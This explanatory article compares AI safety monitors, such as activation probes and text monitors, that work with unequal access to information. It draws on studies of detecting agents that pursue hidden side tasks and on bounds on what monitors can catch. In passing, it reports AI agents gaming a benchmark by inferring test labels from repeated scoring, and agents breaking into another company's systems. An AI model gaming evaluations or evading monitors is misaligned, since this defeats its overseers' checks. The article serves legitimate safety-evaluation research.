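# Fair comparison of safety techniques that have unequal access to information

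## What safety techniques are allowed to see

An AI safety technique is a procedure that makes an AI system behave acceptably, or that detects when it does not. Some techniques change how developers train the system, some monitor it in use, and some search it for faults before release. Researchers rank techniques by comparing their scores on a common task. A technique's *access* is everything it may use, at any stage, and the techniques being compared rarely have equal access. One may use the system's internal computations while another uses only text, or one may be trained on thousands of examples with correct answers while another is given a paragraph of instructions. Researchers cannot tell from a score alone how much of it is due to access.

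*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of detector for catching AI agents that are working on something their users did not ask for. The agents ran in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated tasks, and in some runs the researchers also instructed them to carry out a hidden side task. One detector was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The other was a text monitor, a large language model that reads a transcript of the agent's actions and gives each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random step from after the side task began above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The best probe reached 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena,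 compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitor.

The probe may have won because a model's internals reveal what its text conceals, but it had also been trained on 152,980 transcripts, each labelled for whether it contained a statement the model knew to be false. The researchers chose its settings from up to 32 configurations by testing them on 5,000 more labelled examples. The text monitors received a prompt but no training. They saw neither the agent's private reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the probe read the agent's own activations, and the agent had been instructed to do the side task.

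After each step, the researchers appended a question and a ready-made answer to the transcript, and the probe read the activations there. They compared three wordings of the question on the same transcripts they used for the evaluation, and for BashArena they chose the one that mentions a "hidden side task". On the largest Qwen agent, the one behind the BashArena figures above, that wording raised each probe's score by 3 to 6 points over a more general one, which is more than the winning margin of 0.4 points. In one respect the inequality favored the text monitors, which cost orders of magnitude more to run.

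A text monitor trained on the same labels as the probe would help to show whether the probe's lead comes from the labels or from access to activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested one on a much smaller problem: detecting when a one-billion-parameter model changes its answer because the user has hinted at one. Where the model wrote out its reasoning, a prompted text monitor, a text monitor fine-tuned on labels and a probe trained on the same labels scored 87%, 89% and 91% on an unfamiliar set of mathematics problems. On an unfamiliar set of everyday-reasoning questions, they scored 62%, 64% and 76%. About half of the probe's lead over the prompted monitor in mathematics therefore came from the labels, while nearly all of its lead on the everyday questions came from access to activations. This split is rough because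 fine-tuning also replaced the monitor's written verdict with a numerical classifier, and the proportions in a large agent can't be inferred from a tiny model trained to follow hints.

### The kinds of access

At minimum, a technique can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. This is enough for *red-teaming*, in which people or programs write prompts that try to provoke harmful behaviour and note which ones work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Output-only access still varies, since a monitor may see the final answer, the calls an agent makes to its tools, or the reasoning it writes down before acting. A commercial provider can also narrow the access unintentionally. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a text monitor, it refused to score 3,434 of one agent's 21,720 steps.

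The next kind of information is a model's internals: the weights (the numbers that training fixes), the activations, and the gradients, which measure how much an output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes, which depend on activations, began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a simple classifier could decode from a frozen model, and researchers later turned them into safety monitors. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *AuditBench* (2026), the best black-box auditing tools beat the tools that read activations, so access to internals does not guarantee better results.

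Some faults are easier to find in the training data and documentation than in the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites audits of training data that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets, which earlier users had overlooked. Such audits require access to the data itself. Records of how the developer collected the data and where the system will run also help auditors decide what to test.

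For systems that act in the physical world or in a simulation, a technique may also have a *model of the environment*, which describes what each action leads to. The model is often a probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A *shield* depends on such a model to predict where a proposed action would lead, and it substitutes a safer action if that state is dangerous. A controller without the model has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous, and it may cause accidents while learning.

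A *ground-truth label* is the correct answer for an example, and a technique can use it for training, for choosing settings or for scoring. Fine-tuned classifiers need labels for training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared their probes with two *baselines*, which are simpler or established techniques against which researchers measure a new one. One was a fine-tuned classifier, which they built by replacing the last layer of a language model with a classifier and training the whole model on labelled synthetic conversations. The other was a language model that they only prompted. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that prompting was a strong baseline but that several kinds of probe could overtake it with enough training data, so whether a probe beats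 a prompted model may depend on how many labels are available to train the probe.

Labels take extra work to produce, and they don't always mark exactly what they appear to. Ferreira and colleagues had to run their model a second time, without the hint, to learn whether the hint had changed its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 mark where each side task began, then counted every later step as part of it. Haiku 5.5 was also the text monitor that scored 97.6% on BashArena, and using the same model for both jobs might have slightly favored the text monitor in that comparison.

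Compute is a form of access that is easy to overlook because everyone has some. A text monitor needs a lot of it to reread a growing transcript with a large model at every step. On BashArena, the outside text monitors therefore scored only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes scored every step. The headline comparison uses only the steps that both scored. In deployment, a technique that needs too much compute to run everywhere will miss things in the steps it skips.

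The last kind, *repeated scoring*, is the chance to submit an attempt, see its score and try again. Researchers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to train the technique and the *validation set* to choose its *hyperparameters*, which are settings picked by the experimenter rather than learned in training, such as a learning rate, the layer a probe reads or the threshold for an alarm. They do not use the test set until the end. Each time they see a test score and then change the technique, the test set becomes a little more like a validation set.

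Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of AI agents exactly this chance. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. Their score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (technique's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

A *ceiling* is the score of a reference technique that is deliberately given information the others lack, here the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and a technique reaches 75, its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling. A badly trained ceiling shrinks that gap, which inflates the PGR of every technique that beats the weak model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got a best PGR of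 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

The agents had no direct access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers concede that in effect "our test set is a validation set". Some agents kept whichever random starting point scored best, and some worked backwards from the scores to the labels. Capping submissions suppressed this only when the cap was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the agents' progress was still real. The researchers tested two of the methods on new datasets, and one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics.

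A later experiment shows the same inequality between people and machines. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception benchmarks over several runs, while six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run, but the humans could not revise theirs after seeing a score. Anthropic downplays the result as a direct comparison.

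### Black, grey, white and outside the box

Casper and colleagues sorted auditors' access into levels, using terms from software testing. An auditor with *black-box* access can query the system and study its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, and the auditor can also fine-tune the model. *De facto white-box* access falls between grey and white. It lets the auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy its weights.

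*Outside-the-box* access covers source code, training data, documentation, hyperparameters, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It does not belong on that ladder, because an auditor can have all of these without being able to query the system.

They want auditors to disclose their access because the same verdict means different things at different levels of access. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out. Their example is a model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor with only outputs can try many conversations and report that the answers looked even-handed. An auditor with activations can test whether any classifier can predict the politics a user has revealed from the model's internal state. If none can, the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander, though this isn't proof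 either, since a better classifier might succeed. A report of no problem is therefore weaker evidence from the first auditor than from the second, and readers can't weigh it without knowing what access the auditor had.

The argument also has a political side. Casper and colleagues observe that many calls for audits do not specify any level of access, that companies have lobbied to keep it low, and that early norms tend to stick. A shallow audit can then give a system unearned credibility. They were writing about auditors, but a comparison of two safety techniques has the same structure when the techniques are applied to one system with different levels of access.

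Readers need a list of what each technique received, not just a label such as "grey-box", because papers use these labels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means logs, prompts and records of tool calls, with no view of the internals. Even papers that share definitions can classify the same technique differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adopts the black-to-white levels of Casper and colleagues and classes several interpretability tools as grey-box, but in the original summary table such tools require at least de facto white-box access.

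### Four stages at which access enters

That list also needs to include when each kind of access occurs. A technique can draw on information while someone builds it, while they tune it, while it runs on a new case, and while an evaluator scores it. Descriptions of a technique tend to focus on what it can access while running on a new case.

The probe in the opening case needs no labels when it runs, but it used many during building and again during tuning, and the choice of question drew on the labels meant for scoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report how many side-task steps each detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. They set each detector's threshold on the same innocent steps they used to measure that rate. This favours no detector in particular and does not affect the AUROC figures, but a deployed monitor would need its threshold set beforehand on other data.

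A technique can also use model internals early, before it is applied to the target model. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker uses gradients to craft a harmful prompt against an open model and then tries it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues list the attack as possible with black-box access, which is true for the target, but the attacker still needs white-box access to another model.

The use of labels is easiest to miss in small decisions. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents devised searches the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. The search doesn't identify which end of the direction corresponds to right answers, so the method picks the orientation that agrees more often with the weak model's labels. The rules of the task allowed this. If someone had used the correct answers to pick the orientation instead,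 the probe would have looked just as label-free in use.

Tuning can be even-handed, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which tuned both black-box and white-box methods on a separate validation set. The paper also gave the model that had to guess each secret some prior information about it. This information is easy to miss, but it counts as access at the running stage. Oversight protocols such as debate require the same care. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, decides which to accept. Whatever the judge may read while deciding is part of the protocol's access.

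The table below shows the stage at which some common techniques typically use each kind of access. It leaves out scoring, where the evaluator normally needs labels or human verdicts whatever the technique.

| Technique | Outputs | Internals | Documents | Environment model | Ground-truth labels | Heavy compute | Repeated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | running | – | optional | – | – | varies | – |
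| Prompted text monitor | running | – | – | – | tuning, if labels decide the prompt | running | – |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | building, running | – | – | – | building, tuning | building, running | – |
| Probe | – | building, running | – | – | building, tuning | building | – |
| Audit of training data | – | – | running | – | – | varies | – |
| Shield | – | – | – | running | – | varies | – |
| Automated search for training methods | building | building | – | – | none directly | building, tuning | tuning |

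## Deciding what the comparison should show

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company wants to catch people misusing its chatbot. Its text monitor, which has a prompt but no labelled examples, classifies 82% of test conversations correctly. Its probe, which engineers trained on 2,000 labelled conversations, gets 88%.

The 6-point lead is only weak evidence that the chatbot's activations reveal misuse that its text does not. When the engineers fine-tune the text monitor on the same 2,000 conversations, it scores 87%, so the labels explain 5 of the 6 points and activations account for only 1.

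Whether the company should care about the 6 or the 1 depends on which of three questions it is asking. People often answer one of these questions with evidence for another.

| Question | Hold equal | Let differ | Scores to compare | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which method is better at equal access? | Everything the techniques may use, and the tuning effort | The method | 88% and 87% | The probe makes slightly better use of the same material |
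| What is a kind of access worth? | All other access | One kind of access, with each version tuned | 82% and 87% for labels, 87% and 88% for activations | Labels add 5 points, and activations then add 1 |
| Which package should the company deploy? | The job, the test cases and the tolerable rate of false alarms | Method, access and cost | 82%, 87% and 88%, each with its cost | One package suits this company best |

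### Which method is better at equal access?

In an equal-access comparison, every technique is allowed, but not required, to use the same information. The company has to equalise access by offering the conversations, labels and activations to everyone, because the probe can't work without activations. If the engineers who build the text monitor ignore the activations, that is part of their method. The 82% score doesn't belong in this comparison, because nobody offered that monitor's builders the labels. With 1,000 test conversations, each score would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the probe's remaining lead could easily be luck.

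*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving all the models in a comparison the same tuning and computing resources, and avoiding weak baselines. It also warns against "unsuited" designs, whose analysis does not match the goal of the research. An equal-access comparison would be unsuited if a company only wanted to know which technique to install next week.

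Which technique performs best can also depend on how much access they are all given. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained several kinds of probe on the same labelled chunks of conversation to detect hacking. One was a small recurrent network, which carries information forward as it reads, and a simpler one judged each token (a word or part of one) separately. The two performed similarly with 10,000 labelled chunks, but the recurrent probe improved more as the data increased to about a million chunks.

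### What is a kind of access worth?

To measure the value of one kind of access, researchers add it, hold the other kinds fixed and retune each version of the technique. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, propose varying several resources together. They train a small neural network as the auditor at every combination of access to the model's layers, number of examples and network size. For each combination, they keep the best score among the designs they tried. That score is a lower limit on what the resources allow, because another design might do better.

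The value of access is therefore the difference between the best score with it and the best score without it, not the difference between any two methods. Suppose somebody builds a text monitor that gets 89% from the company's 2,000 labels, so that text monitoring now wins the equal-access comparison by one point. Access to activations is then worth zero points rather than minus one, because a company that has activations can ignore them and run the text monitor. Its value stays at zero until somebody finds a way of using activations that beats 89%.

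In one of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, an auditor tried to spot lies told by four open-weight language models. Without access to the models' hidden layers, the auditor reached an average AUROC of about 73% with 100 transcripts and 90% with 3,000. With the activations of one layer, it reached 92% and 98%. The layer therefore added about 19 points with 100 transcripts but only 8 with 3,000, so the value of activations depended on how many transcripts the auditor had.

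The invented example has the same problem. Its split of 5 points for labels and 1 for activations depends on adding the labels first. A company with activations but no labels could not train an ordinary probe, so it would stay at 82%. Adding labels would then account for all 6 points.

The value of more access also depends on the task. Access to hidden layers helped little when the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, because the classifier's outputs already contain the needed information. When the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different query, seeing only the yes-or-no answer gave an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of data or compute. Even within lie detection, full access added 21 points on one model and 8 on another. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 99%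 to 67% on kinds of lie absent from training, and for some of those kinds more access lowered AUROC.

The trade-off curves in that work overstate performance for every combination of resources, because each point is the best of 64 runs and Goyal and colleagues picked the best run using the test set. The overstatement is probably largest for combinations whose results vary a lot from run to run.

*AuditBench* measures the value of each tool by giving it to an investigator agent, one extra tool at a time. The agent talks to a model and tries to identify the hidden behaviour that trainers gave the model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, but in 22.3% with a tool that shifts the model's activations towards honesty. Extra information can't hurt an ideal investigator, but this agent did worse because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and it followed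 those false leads.

Help with using a tool can matter more than the tool itself. Three ways of prompting the model outside the normal chat format left the agent's success rate at about 35%. The rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second language model generated varied inputs for the same three techniques. Such an experiment measures how valuable access is to a particular user with a particular amount of help, so a report should specify both the user and the help.

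### Which package should the company deploy?

A package comparison evaluates each technique as its operator would run it, with its own access and costs. The candidates should include every package the operator could realistically assemble. If the company already has the 2,000 labels, leaving out the fine-tuned text monitor would exaggerate the benefit of installing the probe. If it has no labels, it must decide whether 5 or 6 more points are worth the price of labelling.

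Alfano and colleagues' headline result is a package comparison. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. They set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. For an operator choosing between the two to watch long agent sessions, this is good evidence for the probe.

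The probe's 20-point lead over the text monitor is poor evidence that access to activations adds 20 points, because the probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks and the text monitor had only a prompt.

The gap between the probe and the text monitor, Kimi K3, was smaller on isolated requests from another benchmark. The probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe raised false alarms on 5.7% of harmless requests, compared with 2.9% for Kimi K3. An operator whose users mostly send isolated requests could reasonably choose the text monitor.

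### The dispute over equal access

Some researchers object that equal access severely weakens techniques designed to exploit access that others lack. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks makes a version of this argument in his post *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. He expects methods based on understanding a model's internals to lose to ordinary training wherever people can easily see the problem in the model's outputs, but sees promise for them where good data or reliable oversight is hard to get. Suppose that all of a classifier's X-rays of pneumonia come from one hospital and all its X-rays of healthy lungs come from another. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and collecting better data could mean moving sick patients. Giving a rival technique balanced X-rays for the sake of fairness would remove the problem that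 the internals-based method was meant to solve.

The opposite complaint is that natural access favors the technique given the most information. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the probes overtook the best prompted text monitor only after McKenzie and colleagues trained them on samples from the kind of data used in the evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that they never gave the fine-tuned text monitors those samples. The samples helped the probes, but they might have helped a text monitor as much.

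Marks also sympathizes with this side. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, an earlier post, calls for new techniques to win a "fair fight". A method that makes a model more honest by using its internals and some honesty-related data should have to beat plain instructions, a prompt containing examples from the data, and fine-tuning on the data.

Marks's example is SHIFT, a technique for classifying people's professions from their biographies when every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. SHIFT finds the parts of the model that respond to gender and disables them. In a fair comparison, other techniques must use the same training data. In what Marks calls a "no holds barred" comparison, they could also use newly collected or generated data that separates gender from profession, and Marks expects that SHIFT would lose. Marks later learned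 that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training was competitive with SHIFT even under the original restrictions.

Defenders of natural access are right about deployment, where it would be silly to throw away activations that the company already has. They would be wrong to cite the 6-point lead as proof that probes are the better method. Defenders of equal access are right about how to compare methods, but they would be wrong to tell a company without labels that its text monitor is as good as the probe.

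The remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether a restriction will hold in practice. If nobody can get balanced X-rays, a comparison without them is both fair and realistic. If getting them takes a week's work, the comparison may still show that a method works as its inventors believe, but a hospital should do the work and get the X-rays.

Medical researchers have had the same argument since the 1960s. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* describes how the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch separated trials meant to explain how a treatment works from trials meant to guide a decision. They imagined a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a tumour more sensitive to the radiation. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to compare the drug followed by radiotherapy with immediate radiotherapy. A scientist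 studying the drug needs both groups to wait 30 days, so that the delay can't explain the result. A trial needs three groups to serve both purposes. In the company's experiment, the fine-tuned text monitor is the third group, and adding it doesn't raise the ethical worries of making cancer patients wait.

### When access cannot be equalised

An outside auditor usually can't get the same access as the developer, because the developer controls the weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Ranking such an investigation against the developer's own would reveal little about either team's methods.

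The developer can test how much the auditor's limited access matters by running the auditor's procedure on the same model, with the same number of queries and no access to internals, and then running its own. If both procedures find the same number of planted faults, the auditor's lack of access to the weights did little harm on faults of that kind. This check depends on the developer being honest and trying as hard with the auditor's tools as with its own.

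Researchers can also measure the value of access on open models and use the result as a guide to closed ones. Goyal and colleagues intend their framework for such controlled studies because it requires every level of access and the correct answers. The value ranged from 8 to 21 points across their four language models, so a result from one model would be only a rough guide to another.

Such measurements can still help an auditor decide what to request. In lie detection, nearly all the benefit of seeing a model's internals came from the layer closest to the output, except on one model, so an auditor might request only that layer. More data can also make up for some missing access, as 3,000 transcripts nearly did, but no amount would have helped the auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers in the swapping task. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*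 (2026) points to another partial remedy, which is to let evaluators see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. They can then estimate its performance directly and rely less on repeated sampling.

### Using a frontier instead of a ranking

To produce a single ranking, the company must decide in advance how many points of performance a given saving is worth. It can avoid this by plotting each package's performance against its cost. One package *dominates* another if it is at least as good in both and better in one. The packages that no other package dominates form the *cost-performance frontier*, and the company can choose among them according to its budget.

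In the invented example, suppose the probe takes much less compute to run than the fine-tuned text monitor. The probe then dominates that monitor, because it also scores a point higher and needs the same labels. The 1-point lead was too small to establish which method is better, but that no longer matters much, since the probe would still be preferable on compute if the scores were tied. The prompted monitor stays on the frontier because it needs no labels. An auditor who can't read activations can't use the probe, so for them the fine-tuned text monitor returns to the frontier.

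A technique's position on the compute axis also depends on its access. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that a probe adds almost no compute only if the text has already passed through the monitored model and somebody has kept the activations. Scoring text from elsewhere takes a full pass through the model. Hardware is also easy to leave out. Alfano and colleagues ran their chatbot on four graphics processors, and when the probe shared one of them, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but increased the hardware by a quarter.

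A frontier can also show useful combinations that comparing two techniques alone would miss. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested a *cascade*, in which a probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, decides the uncertain ones. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe by itself was also on the frontier, as the cheapest option. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was off the frontier because it cost more than Flash and did worse.

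Most of the error bars overlapped, so neighbouring packages on that frontier could easily change places. Their positions also depend on the error measure, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare and blocking innocent users is harmful. An operator more worried about missed attacks would have to recalculate the frontier with its own weights.

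## Separating the effect of information from the effect of the method

A company that has chosen a monitor may still want to know why the monitor makes mistakes. If the text of a conversation contains no sign of misuse, a better text monitor won't help, and the company needs access to other information. If the monitor overlooks signs that are in the text, the company can improve the monitor without more access. A score of 82% could result from either problem. To tell which, the company needs to know how well the best possible monitor would do with the same information.

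### What more information guarantees

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" to mean any source of data about an unknown state of the world. It calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if every expected loss attainable with B's results is also attainable with A's, whatever actions are available and however large the loss from each mistake.

*Garbling* an experiment makes it less informative by adding noise that does not depend on the truth. Suppose detector A raises an alarm on 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Reversing its verdict at random a quarter of the time changes those rates to 70% and 30%. Anyone who has A can therefore imitate a detector with the new rates, so they have no reason to switch to one.

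Blackwell proved that an experiment is at least as informative as any garbled version of it. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) briefly explains why. If experiment B is a garbled version of experiment A, a person with A can garble its results and then copy whatever rule a person with B would follow. The surprising part of the theorem is the converse, that A is more informative than B only if B is equivalent to a garbled version of A. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951 for problems with two possible states, such as harmful and harmless. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended earlier proofs by two other statisticians to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

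Deleting a model's activations from a record and keeping the text is an extreme form of garbling. The best possible monitor with access to both is therefore at least as good as the best possible monitor with access to text alone. The theorem implies no ranking between text alone and activations alone, since neither has to be a garbled version of the other. For example, suppose detector C raises an alarm on 60% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Adding noise cannot turn either A or C into the other, so an operator with too many false alarms might prefer C, while one worried about missed attacks might prefer A.

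### How a technique can do worse with more

Blackwell's guarantee covers the best possible rule, which actual techniques rarely use. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) points out that the guarantee depends on choosing the best action afresh for each result. A fixed rule can do worse with more information.

In an invented example, a monitor judges 100 actions, 60 of them harmful. Missing a harmful action is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the monitor should flag any action with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. However, its builders have fixed the threshold at 50%. With no further information, every action has a 60% chance of being harmful, so the monitor flags all 100, and its only errors are 40 false alarms.

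New information then splits the actions into two groups of 50, with 20 harmful actions in one and 40 in the other. The monitor no longer flags the group with 20, because the chance of harm there is only 40%. It now raises 10 false alarms and misses 20 harmful actions. Its total loss is 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, almost five times what it was before, even though the new information is accurate.

Iqbal and Rainforth split expected loss into the loss of the best possible rule and the extra loss from the rule actually used. The best rule here would still flag everything, so 40 of the 190 is unavoidable and the other 150 comes from the bad threshold. They also prove that, for a rule that acts on correctly calculated probabilities, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that the loss at the current estimate is never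 below the average loss at the estimates that new information might produce. The rule in the example fails this condition, because its loss per action is 0.4 when the estimate is 60% but averages 1.9 when the estimate is equally likely to become 40% or 80%.

Language models can also do worse when they have more information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in news summaries and varied only what it could read. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of faulty items the model flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored 76.9% when it had the original article, and 61.8% when it also had a correct summary written by a person.

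The judge found slightly more of the errors, but it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it treated correct sentences as unsupported whenever the human summary left them out. They got nearly the same result in two repeat runs, but they tested only this judge and this collection of summaries. On questions with a single right answer, adding that answer to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points.

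Extra material can also reduce performance just by making the input longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve everything relevant. So when a technique gets worse after gaining access to more information, as the investigator in *AuditBench* did with the honesty tool, the drop is evidence about the technique, not about how useful the information would be to a better one.

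### The most that any monitor could achieve

For a monitor that must approve or block each record, the effect of information has an exact upper limit. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of records when the system behaves well, and P₁ the distribution when it misbehaves. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of records A:

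TV = max over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|

TV is 0 if good and bad behaviour produce the same mix of records, and 1 if no record could come from both. Suppose records come in three colours. Good behaviour produces 70% green, 20% amber and 10% red, while bad behaviour produces 20%, 30% and 50%. The largest difference is for green records, 70% versus 20%, so TV is 0.5.

Now let A be the set of records that a monitor approves. The monitor correctly approves a share P₀(A) of the good records and correctly blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

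½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV

A monitor reaches this limit by approving exactly the records that are likelier under good behaviour. In the example, it would approve only green records, judging 70% of the good records and 80% of the bad ones correctly, an average of 75%. Deciding some records at random can't beat the limit, because the resulting score is an average of scores that monitors could get without randomness. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) states the equivalent result that the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test add up to at least 1 − TV.

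Giving a monitor more material can't lower TV, because the monitor can still sort records using only the old material. If TV stays the same, so does the limit on balanced accuracy, though the new material may still help a monitor that falls short of that limit. An operator who cares much more about one kind of error than the other needs a different limit.

### Three parts of a shortfall

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses this bound to divide the distance between a monitor's balanced accuracy (BA) and a perfect score. Xu also considers a limited class of monitors, H, such as all those that could be built with a general knowledge of what addresses and dates look like. TV_H is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any monitor in this class can achieve. It can't exceed TV, and the shortfall is the sum of three parts:

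1 − BA = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½ TV_H − BA)

Suppose TV is 0.8, TV_H is 0.6 and the monitor's balanced accuracy is 0.65. Its shortfall of 0.35 divides as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Size | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 0.5 − 0.4 | 0.10 | A more revealing record |
| Knowledge | (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 | 0.10 | Labels or documents that help the monitor recognise suspicious records |
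| Utilisation | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.65 | 0.15 | A better method, prompt or model |

Labels and documents count as access, so in this example access accounts for 0.20 of the shortfall and the method for 0.15. Using a stronger model in this monitor could recover at most 0.15, unless that model also had knowledge the current one lacks.

On real transcripts, nobody knows the TV. The best detector built so far gives only a lower bound. For example, a balanced accuracy of 85% implies a TV of at least 0.7. If a new detector then reaches 90% on the same transcripts, TV must be at least 0.8, and some errors that looked irreducible could have been prevented. Xu avoided this uncertainty by constructing test cases with a known TV.

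### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu tests monitors for an AI service that many customers share. Each monitor reads one customer's request for a personal detail and the assistant's reply, then decides whether the reply contains another customer's data. The test covers 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. Xu draws two of the four at random and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the customer. Clean replies state the customer's own value and leaks state the other one, so both kinds of reply have the same distribution and the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.

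Xu raises TV by replacing some of the leaked values with values of the wrong type, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and TV equals the proportion replaced. At a TV of 0, all nine language models performed at chance, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, they averaged 60.9% and the best model scored 70%, while a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the list for that detail scored 100%.

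The program has the lists and the models do not, but Xu argues that this does not give the program an unfair advantage, because anyone with a general idea of what an address looks like can tell that a blood type isn't one. On this argument, TV_H is also 1 and the whole 39.1-point shortfall is due to utilisation. In a control test, the leaked value was always the same ordinary-looking value from the correct list. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which value to look for could have used the signal. The models averaged 49.8%, and Xu attributes that entire shortfall to missing knowledge.

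Seven of the models also received an extra instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Their average on the obvious leaks rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, and Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16.2 points. On the leaks with a TV of 0, their average stayed at chance, as the bound requires. Xu treats the instruction as part of the method because the models already knew what an address looks like. But whoever wrote the instruction knew which kind of leak to expect, and the builder of a real monitor may not, so a fair comparison should give every technique the same hint.

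### When information and method need each other

A *factorial design* tests every combination of two or more changes. Xu used one to study leaks that no monitor can detect from a single reply, separating the effect of extra information from the effect of instructions for using it. The extra information was a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. The instructions were to block the reply if the stated value differed between runs. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the nine models.

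| | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Models given the rule but only one of the two runs had to guess the value in the other. They guessed correctly 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because they usually repeated the value from the run they were given.

The second run alone added 15.3 points and the rule alone added −0.1, but together they added 39.5. The *interaction* is the part of the gain that appears only when both are present:

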